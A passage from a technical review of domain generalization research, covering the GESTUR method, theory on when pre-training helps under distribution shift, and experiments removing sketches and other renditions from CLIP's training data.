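Suppose a model has two parameters, with the generalization expert at (0, 0) and the task expert at (3, 4), a distance of 5. Let g = (−5, 0), η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The source gradient alone would take the task expert to (3.5, 4), at a distance of 5.32. With the pull, the bracket becomes (−5, 0) + (1.5, 2) = (−3.5, 2), and the task expert goes to (3.35, 3.8), at a distance of 5.07. Its first parameter still rises, so it still learns from the source data, while its second, where the source gradient is zero, moves back toward the generalization expert. The generalization expert then moves to (0.00335, 0.0038). With the printed sign, the task expert would go to (3.65, 4.2), at a distance of 5.56, which is further than with the source gradient alone.

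This is probably only a notation error. A push away from the generalization expert would defeat the method's purpose, and it is hard to see why a stronger push would help, as a larger λ did in one of the experiments below. The code would settle the question, but GESTUR is not among the six popular repositories, out of 34, on the GitHub page of Hyperconnect, the authors' company.

### How much of the pre-trained model remains

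Each step multiplies the pre-trained weights' direct share of the generalization expert by 0.999. The share falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, about 0.7% after 5,000 steps, and about three parts in ten million after 15,000 steps on DomainNet.

The other 99.3% of the average consists of earlier versions of the task expert, which also started from the pre-trained weights and may have stayed close to them, so the model has not necessarily lost that share of what it learned in pre-training. If the task expert's weights never changed, the generalization expert would still be identical to the pre-trained model after 5,000 steps. But by the end of training, the generalization expert is an average of models trained on the source domains, most of them from the last few thousand steps, so "pre-trained stand-in" no longer describes it well.

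The averaging rule also shows what the estimated gradient is made of. If Δₜ is the change in the task expert's weights at step t, repeated substitution gives:

θ_T − θ_G = mΔₜ + m²Δₜ₋₁ + m³Δₜ₋₂ + …

The pre-trained weights cancel out, leaving the sum of the task expert's past changes, with older changes weighted less. A change made 100 steps ago is weighted at about 90%, and one made 3,000 steps ago at about 5%. The pull reverses part of this sum, so it counteracts rapid recent changes but gradually stops counteracting those that last.

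This calculation uses no data from the unseen domain. Pre-training affects it through the starting point, which determines the changes that training makes. The same is true of a pull towards fixed weights (m = 1), except that every past change then counts in full throughout training. GESTUR's forgetting is useful when a lasting change reflects the task. But if all the source hospitals happen to share a staining habit that predicts the label, that habit will also produce a lasting change, and the generalization expert will still learn it, but later.

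### Accuracy and gradient conflicts

Lew and colleagues tested GESTUR on the five DomainBed datasets with three pre-trained models. These are the average accuracies on hidden domains:

| Pre-trained model | ERM | MIRO | GESTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.2% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 61.1% | 73.7% | 75.5% |
| SWAG, RegNetY-16GF | 68.0% | 74.1% | 76.9% |

GESTUR beat MIRO with all three, by between 1.5 and 2.8 points. However, its final model is a weight average, and averaging helps by itself. A fairer comparison is with MIRO combined with the averaging method SWAD, which reached 77.3% with SWAG, slightly more than GESTUR. SMA, which fine-tunes normally and averages the weights along the way, scored 70.8% with CLIP, so averaging without any pull towards a reference accounts for roughly two-thirds of GESTUR's gain over ERM. ERM reached 72.2% elsewhere with a smaller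 learning rate, only 3.3 points below GESTUR.

Moving the reference seems better than fixing it. Hu and colleagues tested L2-SP, which penalizes the squared distance from the original weights, with CLIP on every dataset except DomainNet. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 79.7% for GESTUR on the same four datasets. The gap was 3.8 points on PACS and 16.3 on TerraIncognita, as one would expect if a fixed reference lowers accuracy most where the pre-trained model has learned least about the task. Part of the difference must come from GESTUR's weight averaging, which L2-SP lacks.

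LoRA is a harder test of whether the estimated gradient is needed. It freezes all the original weights and trains small matrices that add to them, without modeling the oracle or estimating anything in the unseen domain. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it averaged 75.0% over the five datasets, half a point below GESTUR. Their own method, PEGO, reached 76.1%. It trains several sets of these matrices and penalizes overlap with the original weights or with one another. Later methods have improved further on the datasets where CLIP had the most to learn. *SHED* reports 87.7% on OfficeHome and 62.5% on TerraIncognita, where GESTUR scored 84.2% and 55.7%.

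Lew and colleagues also checked whether their estimate works as intended by looking at how often gradient conflicts occur during training. These are steps at which the gradient on the source domains and the true gradient on the hidden target domain point in opposing directions, so fitting the sources makes the model worse on the target. Researchers can detect these conflicts because they have the target's labels, which the method never uses. Conflicts were less frequent with GESTUR.

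This supports the claim that GESTUR reduces the bias towards the source domains, but the estimate need not be very informative to do so, because a good method of simply limiting the task expert's movement would produce the same result. The pull reverses part of the expert's recent movement, so it will improve performance on the target domain whenever that movement was hurting it.

### Strengthening the pull on PACS

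Varying λ on PACS gives the clearest evidence that the pre-trained model matters. As λ rose from 0.01 to 0.5, average accuracy with the ImageNet network fell from 88.0% to 73.4%, about 11 points below plain fine-tuning, while accuracy with SWAG rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. MIRO's earlier sweep showed the same contrast with a different penalty.

A strong pull toward the generalization expert slows down both experts, because the task expert cannot move far from the generalization expert, which learns only from the task expert. Both therefore stay close to the pre-trained weights for longer. This does little harm if those weights already suit the target domain, but a lot otherwise.

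The rise in accuracy with SWAG was specific to PACS. On three other DomainBed datasets, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.1 and was lower at 0.5. Even on PACS, a developer would not have obtained the 97.9%, because selection on source data chose λ = 0.05. That gave 96.9%, less than MIRO's 97.4% with the same network. So even with a very good pre-trained model, a developer could not tell from source data how much to rely on it.

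The ImageNet and SWAG networks differ in size, design and training method as well as coverage, so the sweep can't show whether coverage, the obvious explanation, accounts for the contrast. *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* (2024) uses the same two networks as oracle models and finds larger improvements with the better one, but doesn't separate the reasons it is better.

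Some evidence does support coverage. Teterwak and colleagues sorted PACS images by how well pre-training had prepared one model for them. MIRO scored 97.6% on the images that model was well prepared for and 84.7% on the rest. Network size and training method were the same for both groups, although the first may contain easier images. In *SIMPLE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) studied how to choose among many pre-trained models without fine-tuning them. They found that error depended on how well a model fitted the unseen test data, and that no single model was best under every shift, as the largest should have been if only size mattered.

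The network also matters. With MIRO, CLIP's vision transformer averaged 12.5 points more than its ResNet-50 on the same data. Since changing the network alone can make that much difference, coverage may not account for the whole contrast between ImageNet and SWAG.

A pre-trained model can also help when its training data covers the target domain poorly. Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in the ordinary way on three of the four styles in PACS, then tested them on the fourth, sketches. The network that started from random weights scored 24.0%, and the one that started from ImageNet weights scored 79.3%. The pre-trained network evidently learned about edges, shapes and much else from ImageNet's photographs that carries over to sketches.

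A pre-trained model can thus be a good starting point even when keeping its features fixed works poorly. Huang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, trained it on DomainNet's real-world images, and tested it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy was 26.6% when they froze the features and 34.5% when they fine-tuned everything. L2-SP, which pulls the model towards its original weights, raised this to 36.2%. Their own method, which acts only when reducing the source loss would take the model further from those weights, reached 38.0%. The ImageNet features needed to change, but only to a limited extent. GESTUR's 88.0% on PACS at the weakest pull also fits this.

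### The limit for medical images

Lew and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the approximation may fail. A model pre-trained on ImageNet has not been trained on medical images, so it may not approximate the oracle for medical domains even loosely. They left the problem to future work and do not appear to have published a follow-up.

GESTUR's moving reference only partly solves this, because neither a weak nor a strong pull toward it adds information about how tissue looks at other hospitals. A weak pull would let both experts learn what tumour tissue looks like, but only from the source hospitals' slides, and the reference would soon consist mostly of models trained on those slides. A strong pull would slow the learning of both the disease and the hospitals' local habits.

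The more direct remedy is to replace the pre-trained model. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) starts from anatomix, a model pre-trained for biomedical images, and trains a new model on its frozen features. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned anatomix itself, once in full and once with its encoder frozen. Both versions did significantly worse than the proposed method on every dataset. The researchers explain that ordinary training on source data does not guarantee robustness to a shift. Plain fine-tuning was therefore not safe even with suitable pre-training. The experiment does not test GESTUR or any ImageNet model, so it leaves open the case that worried Lew and colleagues.

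## Which failures pre-training can correct: a theorem and tests on ImageNet

A classifier can fail at a new hospital because the slides look unlike any in its training data. It can also fail on familiar-looking slides if it has learned to rely on a shortcut, such as one hospital's stain. An oracle model would avoid both failures. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pre-training can help with unfamiliar inputs but generally does not correct for misleading patterns in the task data. They start with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

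### What survives of the starting weights

The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier. It multiplies an input x by a vector of weights w, and the sign of the score wᵀx decides between two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Training minimizes the logistic loss over the task data:

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx))

The theorem has two conditions. First, the training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the input space, so that some directions are missing from the training data. Second, the loss must have a minimum. (It has none if a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, because larger weights then always reduce the loss further.) Under these conditions, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to:

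ŵ = w* + P w₀

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and P keeps only the part of it perpendicular to W. The term w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The proof uses the fact that each training example contributes a multiple of its input x to the gradient. Every training step therefore changes only the part of the weights that lies in W, and the part perpendicular to W stays fixed. Within W, the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches wherever it starts.

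Suppose there are four training examples, all with the input (1, 0), and three of them have the label 1. Pre-training has supplied the starting weights (0.5, 2). Training raises the first weight to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the model gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. The second weight stays at 2 because the second coordinate is zero in every example. A model that started from (0, 0) would end at (1.10, 0). The two models give the input (1, 0) the same score, so pre-training makes no difference there. On (0, 1), the model that started from (0, 0) scores 0, which is a tie between the labels, while the pre-trained model scores 2, so its classification of this input depends only on pre-training.

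This is useful if the pre-training data varied along the second axis, since the 2 then reflects something the model learned. If the data did not vary along that axis and pre-training was also logistic regression, the theorem applies to pre-training too, and the second weight keeps its initial value, which is usually random. It could as easily have been −2, and the model would then give (0, 1) the opposite label. In this simplest form of the missing-domain case, the weight stays the same through both stages of training and contains no information about the target domain. Neither training loss depends on the weight, so neither can reveal the problem, just as MIRO's loss leaves out the distance between the pre-trained model and the oracle.

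Pulling the model towards its starting weights does not help with this input either. Adding half the squared distance from (0.5, 2) to the loss changes the final weights from (1.10, 2) to about (0.77, 2). In a linear model, training already leaves the weights unchanged in directions missing from the training data, so the penalty affects only the directions that the data cover. In those directions it limits what the model learns from the task, which helps only if the task data are misleading and the pre-trained weight is closer to the truth.

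### In-support and out-of-support shifts

For images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the subspace with a looser idea. A distribution shift is in-support if every input in the shifted data could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if some inputs could not. If 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, reversing these proportions is an in-support shift, because the training set already had some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. Moving from daytime to night-time photographs is an out-of-support shift if the training set had none taken at night.

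They measure the benefit of pre-training by effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher accuracy on shifted data as well, and the relationship is close to a straight line after a suitable rescaling of both accuracies. A line fitted to baseline models therefore predicts how well a model should do under the shift:

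effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

If baseline models with 80% ordinary accuracy typically reach 60% on sketches, a pre-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy that reaches 66% on sketches has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that does better on sketches only because it is a better classifier overall has an effective robustness of zero.

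A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on ordinary data. If its ordinary accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and it still scores 60% on sketches, its effective robustness improves even though it is no more accurate on sketches. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data, and look for methods that improve both.

When models were trained on different data, the choice of ordinary test set can change which ones look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. Each group looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on the other group's dataset. Predicting accuracy under shift from both ordinary accuracies reduced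 the apparent advantage of zero-shot models like CLIP. This is less of a problem for Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparisons on ImageNet, because all their models finished training on it.

### Tests on ImageNet

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then measured 55 pre-trained models after fine-tuning on the same data. The largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80%. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, some of the same models had substantial effective robustness.

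Sketches differ from photographs in many ways, so they also built four artificial shifts with known causes:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tints | in-support |
| Label frequency | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | proportions reversed | in-support |
| New tint | no added tint | random tints | out-of-support |
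| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

The baseline was a vision transformer trained from scratch and measured at different stages of training. The pre-trained models were CLIP and a second transformer of the same size. Their effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. Training the classifier before the rest of the network, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, gave no advantage on the in-support shifts. A very low learning rate did preserve some robustness on those shifts when CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier, but it lowered accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted data.

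The artificial shifts are clean but unlike anything a developer would meet. For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones. They used its output to estimate the ratio of each shifted picture's probability under the ImageNet distribution to its probability under the shifted one, and counted the picture as out-of-support if this ratio was below 0.2. With equal numbers of both kinds, a picture that the classifier gives a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so it counts as out-of-support.

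On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support pictures than on in-support ones. The difference remained after reweighting the pictures so that both groups were equally hard for the baseline models. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support, so a single picture changes accuracy in that group by 0.6 points. The estimate for ImageNet-R is also rough because only 588 of its 30,000 pictures were in-support.

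The method classed 8,080 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 pictures as out-of-support, yet pre-training barely helped on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models do worse on ImageNet-V2 because it has more difficult pictures, not because the pictures are unfamiliar. If so, a classifier can find differences between two datasets that have little to do with why models fail. Pre-training can help on pictures classed as out-of-support, but it is not certain to.

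### Misleading correlations in the task data

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model trained to recognize blond hair can do well by relying partly on gender, and will then do badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CelebA, divided the photographs into four groups by gender and hair colour, and measured the model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. By this measure, the model was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch.

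They then fine-tuned the same CLIP model on just 64 images, made up of 32 pictures of women and an edited copy of each. An image-editing model had changed the hair in each copy from blond to non-blond or the reverse. This removed the misleading correlation, because every face appeared once with each label and so gender, age and hairstyle could not predict the answer. The resulting model had both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on edited pictures were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples. Pre-training also helped the model apply what it had learned to unfamiliar faces, including those of men, who were absent from the edited set.

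The researchers used more than 64 images in total, because they chose training settings by averaging results over 32 random sets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. Hair is also unusually easy to edit. Turning a tumour slide into a healthy one without changing anything else would be much harder. A simpler set of women's pictures, half of them blond, also worked, though not as well as editing.

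In a test of both remedies on satellite images, models trained on images from 2002 to 2012 had to classify images from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy was measured in the region of the world where the models did worst. Starting from CLIP gave some effective robustness, and so did retraining the final layer with equal weight on each region. The two remedies mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both gave the largest gain.

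This limits what a pre-trained model can do in place of an oracle. An oracle would not rely on gender to recognize hair colour, or on misleading features in medical scans, because such shortcuts fail in at least one domain. A new model that only starts from pre-trained weights can still learn these shortcuts from the task data. Under the theorem, because gender varies within CelebA, the task data determine how the model uses it, however large the pre-training dataset is.

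Methods that keep using the pre-trained model during or after training may do better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that combining a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version can reduce the effect of biased task data, because the zero-shot model was not trained on those data. MIRO's penalty, which they did not test, might help for the same reason, but only if the pre-trained model did not already use the same shortcut.

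DomainBed provides little evidence on this point because, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, domain generalization problems are nearly always out-of-support. A model can score well on it and still be seriously vulnerable to misleading correlations. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that such correlations were significantly harder for models to handle than other shifts, even when several of the others occurred together. Large pre-trained models did well on the paper's controlled datasets but were often less effective on its real-world ones.

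### From the linear model to deep networks

The theorem cannot apply literally to ImageNet. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and 1.28 million training images almost certainly vary in every direction of that space. If a linear classifier on those pixels met the theorem's other condition, its final weights would not depend on its starting weights. Deep networks loosely resemble the two-dimensional example because many different networks fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights influence which one training finds.

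Adding even one layer changes the result, because in the two-layer linear networks that Kumar and colleagues studied, fine-tuning also updates the classifier on top, which alters predictions even along the missing directions. In real networks, they found that fine-tuning changed the features of images that resemble the training data more than the features of shifted images. Training the classifier first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller.

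Pre-training can also have less influence than the theorem suggests. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed diagonal linear networks, which build the weight on each input coordinate from products of first-layer and second-layer weights. After pre-training, the researchers kept what the first layer had learned, reset the second, and balanced the network so that its output was zero at the start of fine-tuning. Their solution implies that a coordinate missing from the task data ends with a weight of zero, whatever pre-training learned about it. The input (0, 1) from the earlier example would score 0 instead of 2.

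Pre-training still affects the other coordinates in this model, because fine-tuning more readily uses those that mattered in pre-training. The size of this effect depends on the initial sizes of the weights, and it almost disappears if the second layer restarts with very large weights. Smaller initial weights in the first layer let the network both reuse and refine its old features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected accuracy in ResNets and transformers, though these experiments did not test unseen domains.

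The line between in-support and out-of-support shifts is also less sharp in deep networks than in the linear theorem, where a single training example is enough to cover a direction. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 90% of training images the tint of their class, instead of half, pre-trained models did gain some effective robustness. Only 10% of the images had a random tint, and pre-training may have helped the models learn more from these few counterexamples.

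Pre-trained weights can also do harm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, none of them tennis balls. A model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, remained highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A model trained from scratch was not particularly sensitive to them. Pre-training had covered the unfamiliar object, but what the model had learned about it distracted it in the new task.

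### Guarantees without target data

In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) prove that no training method can make up for missing knowledge of the target domain on every target. They study representations (features) and assume that the developer knows the source distribution exactly, which removes the problem of limited data. Several classifiers may be equally good on the source, so they judge a representation by the one that does worst on the target.

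They assume that the best prediction for an image is the same in every domain where the image can occur, and that every domain has the same set of best predictions. (When the aim is accuracy, this means that no domain lacks a class.) A representation is then optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- A single classifier using the features can predict the labels in all domains as well as the original images allow.
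- The features have the same support in every domain, so any feature vector that can come from a sketch can also come from a photograph.

If sketches of dogs had feature vectors that no photograph has, training on photographs would not determine how to classify the sketches, and the worst of the classifiers that are equally good on photographs would misclassify them. This is the same problem as the undetermined second weight, but in the features instead of the inputs.

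A developer cannot ensure either condition without some knowledge of the target. To show how much this knowledge matters, Ruan and colleagues compare any learned representation with a constant one, which gives every image the same features, so the classifier can only guess the most common label. For every target outside the source's support on which the learned representation does better than the constant one, there are many on which it does worse.

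The proof constructs such a target. Suppose "dog" is the most common label among the source photographs, and a model trained on them classifies a certain sketch as a cat. Let 99% of the target data be copies of this sketch, correctly labeled "dog", and the other 1% be photographs from the source. The trained model is then wrong at least 99% of the time, while a model that always answers "dog" is wrong at most 1% of the time. This target is consistent with the source data because they do not include the sketch.

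Nobody would meet such a domain in practice, and the result does not show how likely the bad targets are. A pre-trained model can still do well on most targets people care about, but its success must depend on knowledge of those targets or on an assumption about them that happens to be true.

Ruan and colleagues also trained representations on PACS with and without the target domain, then looked for bad classifiers by adding wrongly labelled target images to the classifier's training data. The average log-likelihood of the correct label was −0.8 when the representation was trained on all four domains and −4.2 when the target was left out. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 45% and 1.5%.

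Labels from the target are not always necessary. Photographs and sketches of dogs often have similar captions, so learning to match images with captions encourages a model to give them similar features. Ruan and colleagues prove that captions can lead to an optimal representation if they preserve the information needed for the task, if the same range of captions occurs in every domain, and if training also makes the features' support match across domains. CLIP's training comes close to this but has no term to match the supports. It also needs images from the relevant domains, as their DomainBed results suggest:

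| Dataset | ERM from ImageNet | Frozen CLIP | All-domain model from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.7% | 93.7% | 97.2% |
| OfficeHome | 66.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| DomainNet | 41.3% | 52.8% | 66.7% |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0% | 36.9% | 76.5% |

Ruan and colleagues chose settings using target data, so their scores are higher than a developer could expect. They attribute the poor result on TerraIncognita to a probable lack of camera-trap images in CLIP's training data. Yet the all-domain model appears to use the same frozen CLIP network with a few trainable layers on top. If so, CLIP's features already held much of the information needed to recognize these animals, but the classifier could not learn from the source locations' labels how to use it at a new location.

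Stronger guarantees are possible when the target domain comes from the same population as the source domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) consider domains drawn at random from one population, such as hospitals in a country. They assume that some classifier, a modest kind of oracle, has a reasonably low error in all of them, say 30% at most. They ask how many domains a developer must sample to find a classifier that works in nearly all the others.

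The number of domains needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the domain shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of domains in which every combination of success and failure is possible. Two hospitals form such a set if some classifier succeeds at both, another at neither, another only at the first and another only at the second. A classifier's success at one hospital is then no evidence about its success at the other. The guarantee applies better to a new hospital from the same population than to PACS, whose four styles are not a random sample from any population.

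Without random sampling, even many source domains may not help, because they could all be identical to one another and unlike the target. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, therefore settle for a relative guarantee. They consider every classifier with a low error on all the sources, and require the learned model to do nearly as well on the target as the worst of these. They also show that a small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case, unless the sample is large enough to train a model by itself. (This does not contradict the CelebA result, since the worst case makes no use of pre-training.)

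The usefulness of the relative guarantee depends on whether the classifiers that fit the sources agree on the target. In the two-dimensional example, one such classifier has a second weight of 2 and another has a second weight of −2, so the guarantee allows either answer for the input (0, 1).

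## CLIP trained without sketches and paintings

CLIP recognises sketches far better than networks trained on ImageNet. It may have learned about objects in a way that carries over to any style of picture, as an oracle model would, or it may simply have trained on sketches, since its 400 million web images are bound to include many. Both explanations fit a high score on a sketch benchmark, but only the first suggests that CLIP would also do well in a domain that the web hardly covers, such as one hospital's slides. To distinguish the two, researchers have to remove the sketches from the pre-training data and train CLIP again.

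### The source of CLIP's robustness

Compared with earlier classifiers, CLIP learned from more images and a wider range of sources, used captions instead of labels and a different loss, and classifies with text prompts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) tested separately how each of these differences affects effective robustness.

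To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained one network on this text and another on the class labels of the same pictures. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. They also trained a network on YFCC with almost no language. It learned first from the images alone, then from 1.7 million of them that the researchers had labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all of YFCC's captions.

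Prompts and CLIP-like losses made little or no difference to effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that a larger random sample of the same data raises accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images, and Fang and colleagues credit its diversity. But a diverse dataset could have a great variety of photographs, or it could happen to contain the sketches in the test.

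### Removing near-copies of test images

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so later experiments use LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

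They wanted to know how much of CLIP's accuracy depended on such matches. They started with a version of LAION that had about 200 million images, with most duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. The remaining data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

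This procedure removed 8.3 million images, but a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on the sketches, based on the trend among such models. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies explain little of CLIP's advantage, and that it had learned more general features from a large and diverse dataset.

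This test's weakness is that it compares content and style together. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the filter deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and chairs. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that they had not removed every sketch because doing so would require a nearly perfect classifier for a category with unclear boundaries. A tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, might or might not count as a sketch.

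### Removing the whole domain

Some of the same researchers then built a classifier for the purpose. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) distinguishes copies of test images from domain contamination, in which the pre-training data includes images from the supposedly unseen test domain, even if none are copies. The paper groups sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures into one domain, renditions, separate from natural images, which are mostly photographs.

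One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from the 200 million as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Natural images keep fine detail, such as the grain of fur, that renditions simplify or flatten. Collages and images that were mostly text counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

The researchers used the labels to train and test two classifiers. The one for natural images is a fine-tuned CLIP model, and the one for renditions uses Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method of estimating probability ratios. Both were set to a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted were correct. At this precision, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. The researchers then ran the classifiers on the 200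 million web images to produce two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

LAION-Natural still contains some images that are not natural. The natural classifier's precision was 95% on fresh test images, but it is probably nearer 98% on the web data, where natural images make up more than half of the total rather than a third. Any remaining drawings would help a model recognise renditions, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions from the training data.

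At the classifiers' strict setting, at least 7.9% of the web images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. A looser setting gives 13.9% and 1.2%. Cha and colleagues were therefore right to presume that ImageNet contains hardly any drawings. The 2023 experiment filtered out near-copies of images in all six test sets, but according to the classifiers, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions. The filters had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions.

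The benchmarks also mixed natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 images that the researchers labelled from DomainNet's paintings, 101 were natural, and of 1,000 from its real-world images, 111 were renditions. A model that can recognize objects only in photographs can therefore classify some of the images in the painting test set correctly. To prevent this, the researchers used their classifiers to make cleaned versions of the test sets.

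They then trained the same CLIP network, a small vision transformer, from scratch on each of four datasets of 57 million images. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random sample of the web data. The other two were LAION-Natural with 13 or 16 million of its images replaced by renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

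| Training images | Share of renditions | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | close to zero | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | about 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million swapped | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million swapped | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP was less than half as accurate on them. It did slightly better than the other models on natural images, so it was not worse in general. The 13-million-image swap gives the cleanest comparison, because a random web sample also contains many ambiguous images that LAION-Natural lacks. The swap raised accuracy by 23 points on renditions and lowered it by less than one point on natural images. Some of the gain may come from the objects shown rather than the style, because the two datasets were not matched for content.

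Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between LAION-Natural and random web data with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained without renditions was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most of the cleaned rendition test sets, and about equally accurate or better on natural images. They expect the same at larger scales. That is reasonable for this network, but they did not train a larger one, which might transfer more from photographs to drawings.

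The model trained on LAION-Natural had effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks than to that of ordinary CLIP. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without its few non-natural images, and found no significant difference. An ImageNet network's ability to recognize sketches therefore seems to come from photographs.

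The two removal experiments are compatible. The 2023 experiment removed the drawings most like the test images, which lowered CLIP's score by only a few points. CLIP could still learn from millions of other drawings how a few lines can stand for an object, and from photographs what dogs look like. The later experiment removed almost all drawings, and with them the examples CLIP needed to connect drawings to what it had learned from photographs. This result overturns the 2023 explanation that CLIP's features were general enough to work on styles missing from its training data.

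This experiment is also the clearest evidence so far on the oracle assumption. Only the training images changed, unlike in the comparisons of SWAG with ImageNet, and CLIP no longer looked close to an oracle on drawings. However, the experiment measured zero-shot accuracy, not the effect of keeping a new model close to the pre-trained one. Running MIRO from the model trained on LAION-Natural and again from one trained with renditions would test that effect directly.

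### What photographs teach about drawings

An accuracy of 17.8% is still far above the average of about 0.3% expected from random guessing on the rendition test sets, which have between 200 and about 1,000 classes. CLIP had evidently learned something from photographs that applies to drawings, just as ImageNet pre-training had helped with the sketches in PACS.

The researchers also added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. Models trained with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. Still, a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than a much larger number of extra natural images. This suggests that a developer whose target domain is missing from the pre-training data could gain more from a modest amount of data from that domain than from another large batch from the web.

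The best share of renditions depends on the aim. The random web sample, with perhaps 8–14% renditions, came within three points of the dataset with 28%, although its ambiguous images probably helped. The paper is inconsistent about which ratio gives the best combined accuracy on both domains at a fixed total size. Its text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio, so equal numbers would fit both.

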